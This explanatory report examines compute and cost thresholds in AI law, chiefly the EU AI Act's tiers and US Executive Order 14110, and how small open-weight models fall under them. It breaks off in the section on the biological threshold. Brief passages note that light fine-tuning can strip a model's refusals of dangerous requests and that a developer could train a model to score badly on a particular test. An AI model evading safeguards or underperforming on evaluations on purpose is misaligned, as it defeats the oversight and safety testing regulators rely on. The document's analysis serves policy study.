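# Compute and cost thresholds in AI law and the exemption of small open models

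## What is a compute threshold, and why did lawmakers adopt it?

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train an AI model, above which a law places safety duties on the model or its developer. These duties include notifying a regulator, testing for dangerous abilities, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the first such threshold in October 2023. The European Union's AI Act followed in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois have since put compute thresholds into state law. Some of these laws also set a threshold for training cost or the developer's annual revenue.

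Every such threshold leaves a much larger group of models below it, with few or no duties. That group includes almost all the small models that anyone can download for free. Whether they belong there depends partly on what they can do and what it would cost to regulate them, but first on what the threshold measures, because a model can be small by one measure and large by another.

### What the number counts

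A language model is a large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, software feeds the model text in short pieces called tokens (a word or part of one), has it predict the next token, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the trained parameters for anyone to download and run.

Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplications and additions. Each of these is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of FLOP in the whole training run. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article by Pistillo and colleagues, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed is the number of operations it performs each second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's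 A100 processor, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, one A100 would need about ten years to reach 10^23 FLOP and about a thousand years to reach 10^25.

Anyone who knows two facts about a language model can estimate its training compute with a short formula:

C = 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters used on each token and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 6 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. A second pass, backwards through the network, calculates how each parameter contributed to the error. This takes about twice as much computation, adding four operations per parameter. The formula leaves out the computation that relates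 the tokens of a passage to one another, which is minor as long as passages are short compared with the width of the network. It also omits failed experiments and the refinement that follows the main run.

Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model from the Qwen Team, has about 4 billion parameters, few enough to run on an ordinary laptop. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the team trained every model in the family on about 36 trillion tokens. Qwen3-4B's training compute was therefore about 6 × (4 × 10^9 parameters) × (36 × 10^12 tokens), or about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

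Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model Meta released in 2024, is at the other end of the range. The model uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Meta reports the same figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), but it may well have used the same formula, so the match is weaker confirmation than it seems.

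DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, far more than Llama, but training it took less than a tenth of the compute. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most of the network is divided into many small sub-networks and a routing step picks a few of them for each token. As a result, only 37 billion parameters are active at a time. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a figure of 14.8 trillion training tokens, which puts the training compute at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If all 671 billion parameters had been active for every token, the total would have been about 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

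So a model can have a huge number of parameters and still take little compute to train, or the reverse. Qwen3-4B has less than one per cent of DeepSeek-V3's parameters but took about a quarter of its training compute, because the Qwen Team used some 9,000 tokens for each parameter, where Meta used about 39 for its flagship. Developers have a commercial reason to train a small model for so long, since it is cheap to run afterwards. Most people use "small model" to mean one with few parameters, but under these laws it is one that took little compute to train.

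Releases from 2026 show the same thing more clearly. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The flagship has about 375 billion parameters and uses about 23 billion of them per token. Its main training run covered 15.1 trillion tokens and took roughly 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Another model in the family has about a tenth as many parameters, 32 billion, but uses all of them for every token. It was trained on 22 trillion tokens, which took about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about twice as much computation as the flagship's main run.

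DeepSeek's newer open-weight model, V4-Pro, is close to the 10^25 threshold at which the EU's heavier duties begin. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the model has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9.7 × 10^24, three per cent below the threshold, but this estimate is too rough to show which side the model is on. In the cases that Heim and Koessler knew of in 2024, refinement after the main training run usually added about one per cent, but in one case it added as much as 14 per cent. An increase of 14 per cent would put V4-Pro over the threshold.

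*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes Kimi K3 as the largest open-weight release up to July 2026. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and activates 104 billion. Training a model of that size passes 10^25 FLOP after about 16 trillion tokens, less than half the number DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, so K3 is very probably over the threshold. A model can be open-weight without being small, as the largest open models now are.

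### Three lines and their price

Three compute thresholds recur in the laws, and the highest is a thousand times the lowest. The lowest is 10^23 FLOP, which is the European Commission's minimum for a "general-purpose AI model" in its guidelines, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Executive Order 14110 used the same number for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that above 10^25 FLOP, EU law presumes that a model matches the most advanced ones and so carries systemic risk. The executive order set its general threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and California's vetoed bill SB 1047 adopted that figure.

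Estimates of the cost of reaching a compute threshold differ, mostly because they include different expenses. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26. They assume a price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip and count only the main training run. Rental cost is proportional to compute, so 10^23 FLOP would cost about $70,000 at the same rate.

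DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours to train V3, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed $2 an hour. The training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $17 million at the same cost per operation, more than double Heim and Koessler's estimate. The hourly prices are nearly the same, so the difference must come from how many operations each chip performed per second. Heim and Koessler's figure implies about 7 × 10^14, and DeepSeek got about half of that in its main run. The higher cost estimate is probably the safer guide.

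| Training compute (FLOP) | Model or legal line | Chip rental at the two rates |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 × 10^22 | K2-Horizon 0.9B | $19,000 to $46,000 |
| 10^23 | EU floor for a general-purpose AI model | $70,000 to $170,000 |
| 8.6 × 10^23 | Qwen3-4B | $0.6 million to $1.5 million |
| 2.1 × 10^24 | K2-Horizon 375B | $1.5 million to $3.6 million |
| 3.3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3 | $2.3 million to $5.6 million |
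| 9.7 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $6.8 million to $16.5 million |
| 10^25 | EU presumption of systemic risk | $7 million to $17 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | Llama 3.1 405B | $27 million to $65 million |
| 10^26 | Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047 | $70 million to $170 million |

The narrowest measure of a model's cost counts only chip rental for one successful training run. DeepSeek's figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. The European Commission estimates that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions of euros, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a public database from a research group that tracks the industry, gives a figure of tens of millions of dollars. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) added up hardware, energy and staff costs for the largest models and found that chips and staff each cost tens of millions of dollars for systems such as GPT-4 and Gemini. They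 estimated that the cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million to develop. By comparison, chip rental for its roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP would be $14 million to $34 million at the rates above.

The gap between the two rental estimates matters for any law that sets a threshold in dollars. SB 1047 combined the threshold of 10^26 operations with a requirement that the training compute be worth more than $100 million. That sum falls between the two estimates for 10^26 operations, so whether the bill covered a model just over the compute threshold could have depended on how efficiently its developer ran the chips.

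### Why compute

The main argument for using compute as the measure is that it tracks what models can do. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and measured their loss, the error in predicting text the models had not seen. Loss fell along a smooth curve as compute rose, provided the developer split the compute sensibly between a larger model and more text. The curve is a power law with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. Such relations are called scaling laws. If this one held across the whole range, going from 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP would cut the loss by about 29 per cent.

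That number deserves some caution for two reasons. First, the largest standard run in the study used roughly 10^21 FLOP by the formula above, a hundredth of the lowest legal threshold, so the thresholds rely on extrapolation. Later practice has supported it. Meta, for example, used scaling laws to choose the size of its 405-billion-parameter model. Second, lawmakers are concerned with a model's abilities rather than its loss, and abilities follow loss unevenly. Pistillo and colleagues cite the development of GPT-3, where small versions scored near zero on arithmetic and performance then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which counts a nearly right answer as wrong. The reply is that all-or-nothing is often the standard that matters, as when a driver wants to know how often a car crashes.

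Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but all three correlations are loose. The last may be the loosest, because harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and how well institutions cope. Compute also becomes a weaker proxy over time, as better training methods lower the amount needed to reach a given capability.

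Compute is a crude measure whose main advantage is convenience, which matters a lot in regulation. Developers plan large training runs in detail and know the compute before they begin, so a duty can apply before release and even during training, when the model could already be stolen. The drafters of the AI Act reasoned that providers allocate computing resources in advance and can therefore tell whether a model will cross the threshold. A capability test, by contrast, requires a finished model. Compute is also hard to game. A developer can train a model to do badly on a particular test without reducing its abilities, but using less compute with the same methods produces a worse model.

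Outsiders can also check the number, at least in principle. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so a regulator could work out the total from the bills without seeing the training data or the design. But there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and an outsider without the bills has to guess. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI used the company's remark that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to estimate a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, which covers nearly the whole gap between the EU and American thresholds. Heim and Koessler think the exact method of measurement is not critical, because the compute of the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. They are right about the frontier as a whole, but for a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is three per cent from a threshold, the method could determine which side it falls on.

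The last advantage is that a high threshold spares developers with little money, because compute is expensive. A university group or a startup will rarely spend $17 million on one run, and Pistillo and colleagues list sparing small companies, academic institutions and individual researchers among the main merits of a threshold. This protection weakens as compute gets cheaper. The computation that a dollar buys from AI chips has doubled about every 2.1 years, according to figures that Heim and Koessler cite. At that pace, the cost of a fixed number of FLOP falls tenfold in seven years, and a threshold that once applied only to the largest companies begins to apply to ordinary firms.

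### A filter, not a verdict

Because compute is a crude proxy, both works support thresholds only conditionally. Heim and Koessler want a threshold to serve as an "initial filter" that identifies models for closer scrutiny, which should then determine what the developer must do. They argue that the rougher the measure, the less burdensome and more reversible the duties it triggers should be. A law can reasonably require a company whose model crosses the threshold to notify the government, run evaluations and assess risks. It can also require some precautions, such as tight security, provided the company may drop them once tests show that the model does not need them. Pistillo and colleagues add that the law should include a way to update the threshold.

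Other fields of regulation also use thresholds this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess their systemic risks. Regulators use these thresholds to decide where to start, and a platform with 44 million users can still cause harm.

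The second stage can correct the threshold's mistakes only for models above it. If one of those models is harmless, the second stage can show this and relieve the developer of obligations. A dangerous model below the threshold never reaches that stage unless the law provides another way in. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that a high threshold may cover too few models, and they expect other laws to cover some of the low-compute models that carry significant risk. Both works also single out narrow models in biology and chemistry, where scaling laws are less established and modest compute may be enough to do harm.

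Missing a risky model is more serious when its weights are open, because once the developer has published them, others can train the model further and no one can recall it. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that open models may warrant a lower threshold for at least some duties, whereas most of these models now benefit from an exemption.

### Two reasons to leave small models alone

People defend the exemption with two claims that are easily confused. One is that models trained with little compute cannot do the things that would cause large-scale harm. Pistillo and colleagues rely on this claim when they argue that smaller general-purpose models had not yet posed extreme risks and that a lower threshold was therefore unwarranted "at this time". Tests of current small models can support or refute the claim, but evidence from 2024 does not show that it holds in 2026.

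The other argument is that regulating all small models would take more effort than it is worth, whatever they can do. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer from the time of the SB 1047 veto, makes this case. It argues that without a threshold, regulators would have to require dangerous-capability tests for every new model. Startups could not afford these tests, and developers would run thousands of evaluations on models that foreseeably pose no risk. The article concedes that such a regime might catch some dangerous models that a compute filter would miss, but holds that this would not justify the expense.

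Model counts give this second claim some support. More than 200 models had passed 10^23 FLOP when Pistillo and colleagues wrote, while Epoch AI counted just over 30 above 10^25 in June 2025. The first model estimated to pass 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected that about 30 would do so by the start of 2027. Lowering the threshold therefore multiplies the work for regulators as well as firms. But the strength of the claim depends on how burdensome the duty is. It is a strong argument against requiring a full battery of biological and cyber tests for every model that fits on a laptop, but a very weak one against requiring a short notice to a regulator or testing only the few most capable small models.

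One claim can fail or weaken while the other still holds. If tests showed that a small open model gave real help to someone trying to make a bioweapon, the claim about danger would be false for that model. The claim about cost might still hold if thousands of modified copies were already in circulation and no duty on the original developer could affect them. If small models remained harmless but a cheap and reliable test became available, the cost argument would be much weaker, and the exemption would depend mainly on the argument from danger.

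A compute threshold is also poorly matched to the goal of protecting firms of limited means, because it measures the model and not the company. Alongside its flagship model, Meta released a Llama with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text, which works out to roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP. It would get the same exemption as a startup's model of that size. Meta can plainly afford to test its model, so the only reason to exempt it would be that the model is safe. Lawmakers could distinguish the two companies only by using a test of the developer's income.

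## What does the EU AI Act ask of a small open model?

The EU AI Act assigns duties by sorting models into three tiers of training compute, with no income test. Most small open models are in the bottom or middle tier. In the middle tier, the Act requires less of developers who use a genuine open-source licence. They must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, but have few other duties.

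| Training compute (FLOP) | Usual legal status | Developer's duties | Duties that an open-source licence removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^23 | Not a general-purpose model | None under the general-purpose rules | None to remove |
| 10^23 to 10^25 | General-purpose model | Technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, EU representative (foreign developers only), copyright policy, training-data summary | The first three |
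| Above 10^25 | Presumed to carry systemic risk | All of the above, plus notification, evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity | None |

The upper threshold is in the Act, but the lower one comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which do not bind developers. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the Commission alone enforces these rules, through its AI Office, and it intends to base enforcement on the guidelines. Developers therefore have good reason to treat 10^23 as the threshold.

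### The floor at 10^23

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition contains no numerical threshold. The closest thing to one is in Recital 98, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which treats models with "at least a billion of parameters" and a large amount of training data as general.

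The European Commission wanted a test that developers could easily apply to themselves, so it turned this remark into a compute threshold. Training compute reflects both the number of parameters and the amount of data, so the test doesn't need a separate limit for each. The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because developers typically use about that much to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset.

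It based this on compute estimates for eight unnamed models with 0.6 billion to 3.8 billion parameters, which ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest model, with 3.8 billion parameters, had the lowest estimated compute because its developer used only 3.3 trillion tokens. The smallest, with 600 million, came to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because its developer used 36 trillion. So the smallest model is above the floor and the largest is below it, the reverse of what Recital 98 would suggest.

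The Commission first proposed a floor of 10^22 FLOP, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final versions by the law firm Orrick. It raised the floor to 10^23 after deciding that its examples below that level were unrepresentative, because academic groups and non-profits had trained those models purely for research. That reason concerns who trains the models rather than what the models can do. The smallest K2-Horizon model, which a university trained with about 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP, is above the draft floor but below the final one.

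Besides the compute threshold, the test requires a model to generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The result is only indicative. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well, while a model below 10^23 is general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it handles a wide range of tasks competently. Models of the second kind may become more common as training methods improve, and the Commission accepts that its approach may have to change.

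The test also leaves out specialised scientific models. For example, the Commission says that a model of weather or physical systems trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose. By the same reasoning, a model that produces only protein or DNA sequences would be outside the rules whatever its compute. The Commission could not classify it as a systemic-risk model either, because only general-purpose models can be in that class. Yet Heim and Koessler, and Pistillo and colleagues, identify narrow biological models as possibly dangerous at modest compute.

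### What an open-source licence removes

In the middle tier, the duties fall on the "provider". This is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, whether for payment or free. Uploading a model to a public download site counts if people in the EU can get it there. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four main duties:

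- keep technical documentation, covering training, testing and evaluation results, for the AI Office and national authorities to request
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including copyright holders' decisions to opt out of data mining
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

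A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. A qualifying open-source licence removes this duty and the first two on the list. The copyright policy, the training-data summary and a general duty to cooperate with the authorities remain.

The Act gives two reasons for the exemption: open models contribute to research and economic growth, and publishing the weights, architecture and instructions for use already provides much of the transparency that the documentation is for. The copyright duties still apply because a developer can publish every parameter and reveal almost nothing about the training text.

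Article 53 requires the documentation to include evaluation results, but no duty in this tier requires a developer to test whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. The same is true of a closed model trained with 10^24 FLOP. Small open models are therefore free of safety duties because they fall below the compute threshold, and the open licence mainly saves paperwork. That paperwork has some value to a regulator, because without it the AI Office has no ready-made file on how the developer trained and tested the model.

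An open-weight model qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it, and its developer publishes the parameters, the architecture and information on use. The European Commission says a licence does not qualify if it limits use to research or non-commercial purposes, bans redistribution, requires separate licences for particular commercial uses, or sets extra conditions for companies with many users. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, so on the Commission's reading Meta would have the full set of middle-tier duties even for the 8-billion-parameter model. A licence may still require credit to the developer, or require others to share modified versions on the same terms. It may also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental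 rights, if the restriction is proportionate and does not discriminate.

The developer must not charge for the model either, and the Commission reads this broadly. A developer loses the exemption by offering the model free to academics but charging businesses, by making users buy support, or by hosting it only on a site that charges or shows paid advertisements. Collecting users' personal data in exchange for access also counts as payment, unless the developer uses the data only to keep the model secure. The developer can sell optional services, including premium versions, and keep the exemption, so a company can give away a small model to attract customers for a larger one.

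### Open-source systems

Article 2(12) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) separately excludes AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act. The Act treats a model as a component of a system, so a chatbot is a system and the file of weights it runs on is a model. The Act still applies if the system is high-risk (as some tools for hiring or policing are), falls under the prohibited practices in Article 5, or has transparency duties under Article 50, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine.

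These exceptions do not depend on compute, and one was recently expanded. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended Article 5 to prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as systems where such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. The preamble mentions open-source releases only as a factor in deciding which corrective measures are reasonable after someone circumvents the safeguards. A small open image generator can therefore be exempt from nearly all the model duties and still be illegal to offer as a system.

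### Above 10^25

Article 51 creates the top tier. In the version on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, current to 27 July 2026, paragraph 1 places a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk class if it meets either of two conditions:

- (a) suitable technical tests, such as benchmarks, show that it has high-impact capabilities
- (b) the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those in (a), taking account of the criteria in Annex XIII. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of experts that advises it.

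Under paragraph 2, a model is presumed to meet condition (a) once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Paragraph 3 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when technical progress makes this necessary.

The provider of a model in this class must meet four further duties, which the European Commission summarises in its FAQ:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave
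- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, from development through to use
- track and report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse.

The open-source exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so their developers must also meet the documentation duties. The developer of an open model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations avoids all these duties unless the Commission designates the model as having systemic risk. For an open model, evaluation and risk assessment before release matter most, since protecting the weights against theft achieves little once anyone can download them.

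The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total training compute before training begins. They report it to two significant figures and explain their method, and the estimate need only be accurate to within 30 per cent. The total includes fine-tuning as well as the main run, but not the training of a larger model whose outputs the provider distils.

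These counting rules matter for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is about three per cent below the threshold. With a 30 per cent margin, two honest estimates could put the model in different tiers.

A provider above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption. It sends its arguments with the notification and must supply evidence, which can include benchmark scores and forecasts. The European Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason to leave a model out of the class, because in its view a model with safeguards still poses risks that someone must manage. The duties continue while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

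### Below the line without a finding of safety

Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, but the Act does not presume that a model below that threshold lacks them. Condition (a) is about capabilities, and compute is one way to establish them. As the article is worded, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP that matched the best in the world would already belong in the systemic-risk class.

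In practice, the developer of a small but exceptionally capable model might never report it. Under the Commission's guidelines, until it adopts further benchmarks or indicators, only crossing the compute threshold or making a large enough modification to a model already in the class triggers the duty to notify. A developer below the threshold who suspects that its model is exceptionally capable has no benchmark score to check it against and no notification to file. It may voluntarily sign up to the safety commitments in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which providers can use to demonstrate compliance.

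The Act defines high-impact capabilities as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", a level the Commission expects to change as capabilities increase. A small open model released in 2026 could equal the best model of 2024 and still be far from the most advanced of its own time. If the 2024 model could help someone do serious harm, the newer one presumably can too, and anyone can download it. Yet only the older model would have had high-impact capabilities under condition (a) when it was released. The Act's "systemic risk" is therefore narrower than danger in the ordinary sense, because it covers only risks specific to the most capable models.

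The Act reaches models below the threshold through designation under condition (b). Recital 111 presents this as a complement to the threshold, for models with capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the models the threshold captures. Annex XIII sets out the criteria. The excerpt on Prighter's *Annex XIII* page begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, the training compute (or substitutes such as cost, time and energy) and the kinds of input and output. Recital 111, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, adds the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can access. The European Commission has said that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

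Several of these criteria are poorly suited to small open models. A small model's parameter count and compute will weigh against designation almost by definition. A popular model's user numbers should weigh in favour, but a developer who posts weights for download may have no registered users and no idea how many people run copies. Because the Act uses the word "impact", the Commission could designate a widely used model that is well behind the frontier. But the impact has to be equivalent to that of the most advanced models, which would be hard to prove for a model small enough to run on a laptop.

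The threshold also determines who has the burden of proof. The provider of a model above it must show that the model does not belong in the class, whereas the Commission must notice a model below it, gather evidence and reach a decision. The additional duties for a model below the threshold start only when the Commission informs the provider, and by then an open model may have been copied many thousands of times. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

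It is unclear whether the European Commission has ever designated a model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk. The text on the Commission's *Article 52* page requires it to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Neither that page nor the Commission's guidance on general-purpose models names a designated model below that threshold. Unofficial reports of designations would need to be confirmed by a Commission decision or an entry on the official list.

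### Modified copies

People who download an open model often train it further, and the result may behave very differently from the original. The Act does not specify when such a person becomes the provider of a new model. The European Commission treats anyone who modifies a model using more than a third of its original training compute as the provider of the modified version. Someone who uses less is normally not considered its provider.

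For Qwen3-4B, a third of the original training compute is about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Reaching that would mean training the model on another 12 trillion tokens, and renting the chips would cost roughly $200,000 to $490,000 at the rates given earlier. Hardly any hobbyist or small company does this, and the Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present.

If the modifier doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold replaces the fraction. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The second figure, about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, is less than an eighth of the threshold for modifying Qwen3-4B. A developer who publishes parameter and token counts therefore reduces the legal risk for people who build on its model, because they can estimate the original compute.

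In the middle tier, a modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the changes, and the copyright policy and data summary have to cover only the new data. If the original model carries systemic risk, the modified version is presumed to carry it too, and the modifier takes on the full set of safety duties.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because further training on a given amount of data takes more compute when the model is larger. That makes the rule fair between large and small models, but not a good measure of risk. A short round of training on a small, well-chosen dataset can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests, using a tiny fraction of the original compute. The person who does this will usually have no obligations as a provider. If the original model is below 10^25 FLOP, its developer will not have had to assess how easily others could do this either.

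### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require providers to reduce risks or recall a model from the market, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a small developer can be fined up to €15 million.

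Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can require access to a model's weights and source code, and can ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and what appears at first sight to be an infringement. The infringement requirement limits what the Commission can do about small models, because failing to test for dangerous abilities is not an infringement for the developer of a model below 10^25 FLOP. The Commission would have to designate the model first or find some other breach.

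The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties. In November the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The same newsletter describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including the compute figures. Without such checks, a developer just below 10^25 is in the middle tier largely because of what it reports about itself.

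### Three models in the tiers

Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the upper threshold. The Act therefore presumes that the model carries systemic risk, and publishing its weights does not exempt it. Meta could try to rebut the presumption, and its case gets stronger with time because the Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. A model from 2024 is now far behind them.

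Training DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the systemic-risk threshold, so the model is in the middle tier. If its licence qualifies, DeepSeek needs only the copyright policy and the training-data summary. But when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, it described the model in its technical report as comparable to leading closed models. That is close to the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, so V3 could plausibly belong in the systemic-risk class even though it doesn't trigger the duty to notify.

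Qwen3-4B is also in the middle tier. Training it took 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, more than eight times the floor, even though it runs on a laptop. The Qwen Team released it under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that allows commercial use, modification and redistribution. Its developer therefore does not have to prepare a technical file, appoint an EU representative or test the model for dangerous abilities.

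None of these three developers has to comply yet. All three models were on the market before 2 August 2025, and developers of such models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page. The extension also covers later versions that the same developer builds from the same main training run. DeepSeek-V4 and the K2-Horizon family came out in 2026 and get no extension, so for any of these models above 10^23 FLOP, the developer must already meet the duties of the model's tier.

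## What did US Executive Order 14110 require, and what is left of it?

Executive Order 14110 required developers of the largest AI models to report on them to the US government. It did not require licences or ban any models. President Biden signed it on 30 October 2023 and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, so it no longer imposes any duties. Its general threshold of 10^26 operations has outlasted the order, first in state legislation and now in the main AI safety bill before Congress.

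### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) set out the reporting duties. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that grants presidents powers over industry for national defence. Companies developing, or intending to develop, a "potential dual-use foundation model" had to describe their current and planned training, who held the model's weights, and how they protected the training and the weights from attackers. They also had to submit the results of red-teaming (adversarial testing).

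The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had already done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. Companies that had done no such testing had no results to report. A company with alarming results could still release the model or publish its weights, as long as it reported them to the government.

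The order left Commerce to decide which models and computing clusters the duties covered, and to update the criteria regularly. In the meantime, three thresholds applied:

- 10^26 operations for any model
- 10^23 operations for a model trained primarily on biological sequence data
- 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster, if its machines were in one data centre and connected at over 100 gigabits a second.

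The first two thresholds counted integer as well as floating-point operations, so a developer could not avoid them by switching to integer arithmetic. The third applied to the speed of a computing cluster. A cluster at that threshold would need about 320,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips and, at its theoretical maximum speed, could perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days. Its owner had to report its location and computing power, even if nobody had trained a large model on it.

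No model is known to have passed 10^26 operations while the order was in force. Grok-3, the first model estimated to have done so, came out a month after the revocation. But the reporting requirement also covered planned training, so a company could have to report long before it had a finished model. In January 2024 the White House said that the Commerce Department had begun using the Defense Production Act to compel these reports.

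The order came closest to a prohibition in its provisions on cloud computing. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models, and to cut off foreign resellers that failed to pass on the same information. Foreign customers would still have been allowed to train the models.

### A size limit in the definition

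The order also used model size as a criterion. It defined a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, works in many contexts, "contains at least tens of billions of parameters", and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model that met these criteria qualified even if it had safeguards.

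The second half of that definition describes what a model can do, which suits open models well because anyone with the weights can try to remove the safeguards. But the definition also requires a minimum parameter count, so Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters, could not have been a dual-use foundation model under the order, however dangerous its abilities.

For general models, this made no practical difference to reporting. A model with 10 billion parameters would reach 10^26 operations only after training on about 1,700 trillion tokens, about fifty times the text that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. Any model above the general compute threshold would therefore have plenty of parameters. A biology model, however, could meet one test without meeting the other.

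### The biological threshold

A biological sequence model is trained on strings of letters that stand for the building blocks of DNA or proteins, much as a language model is trained on text. The order set the threshold for these models at a thousandth of the general one, low enough that a university laboratory could afford to reach it.

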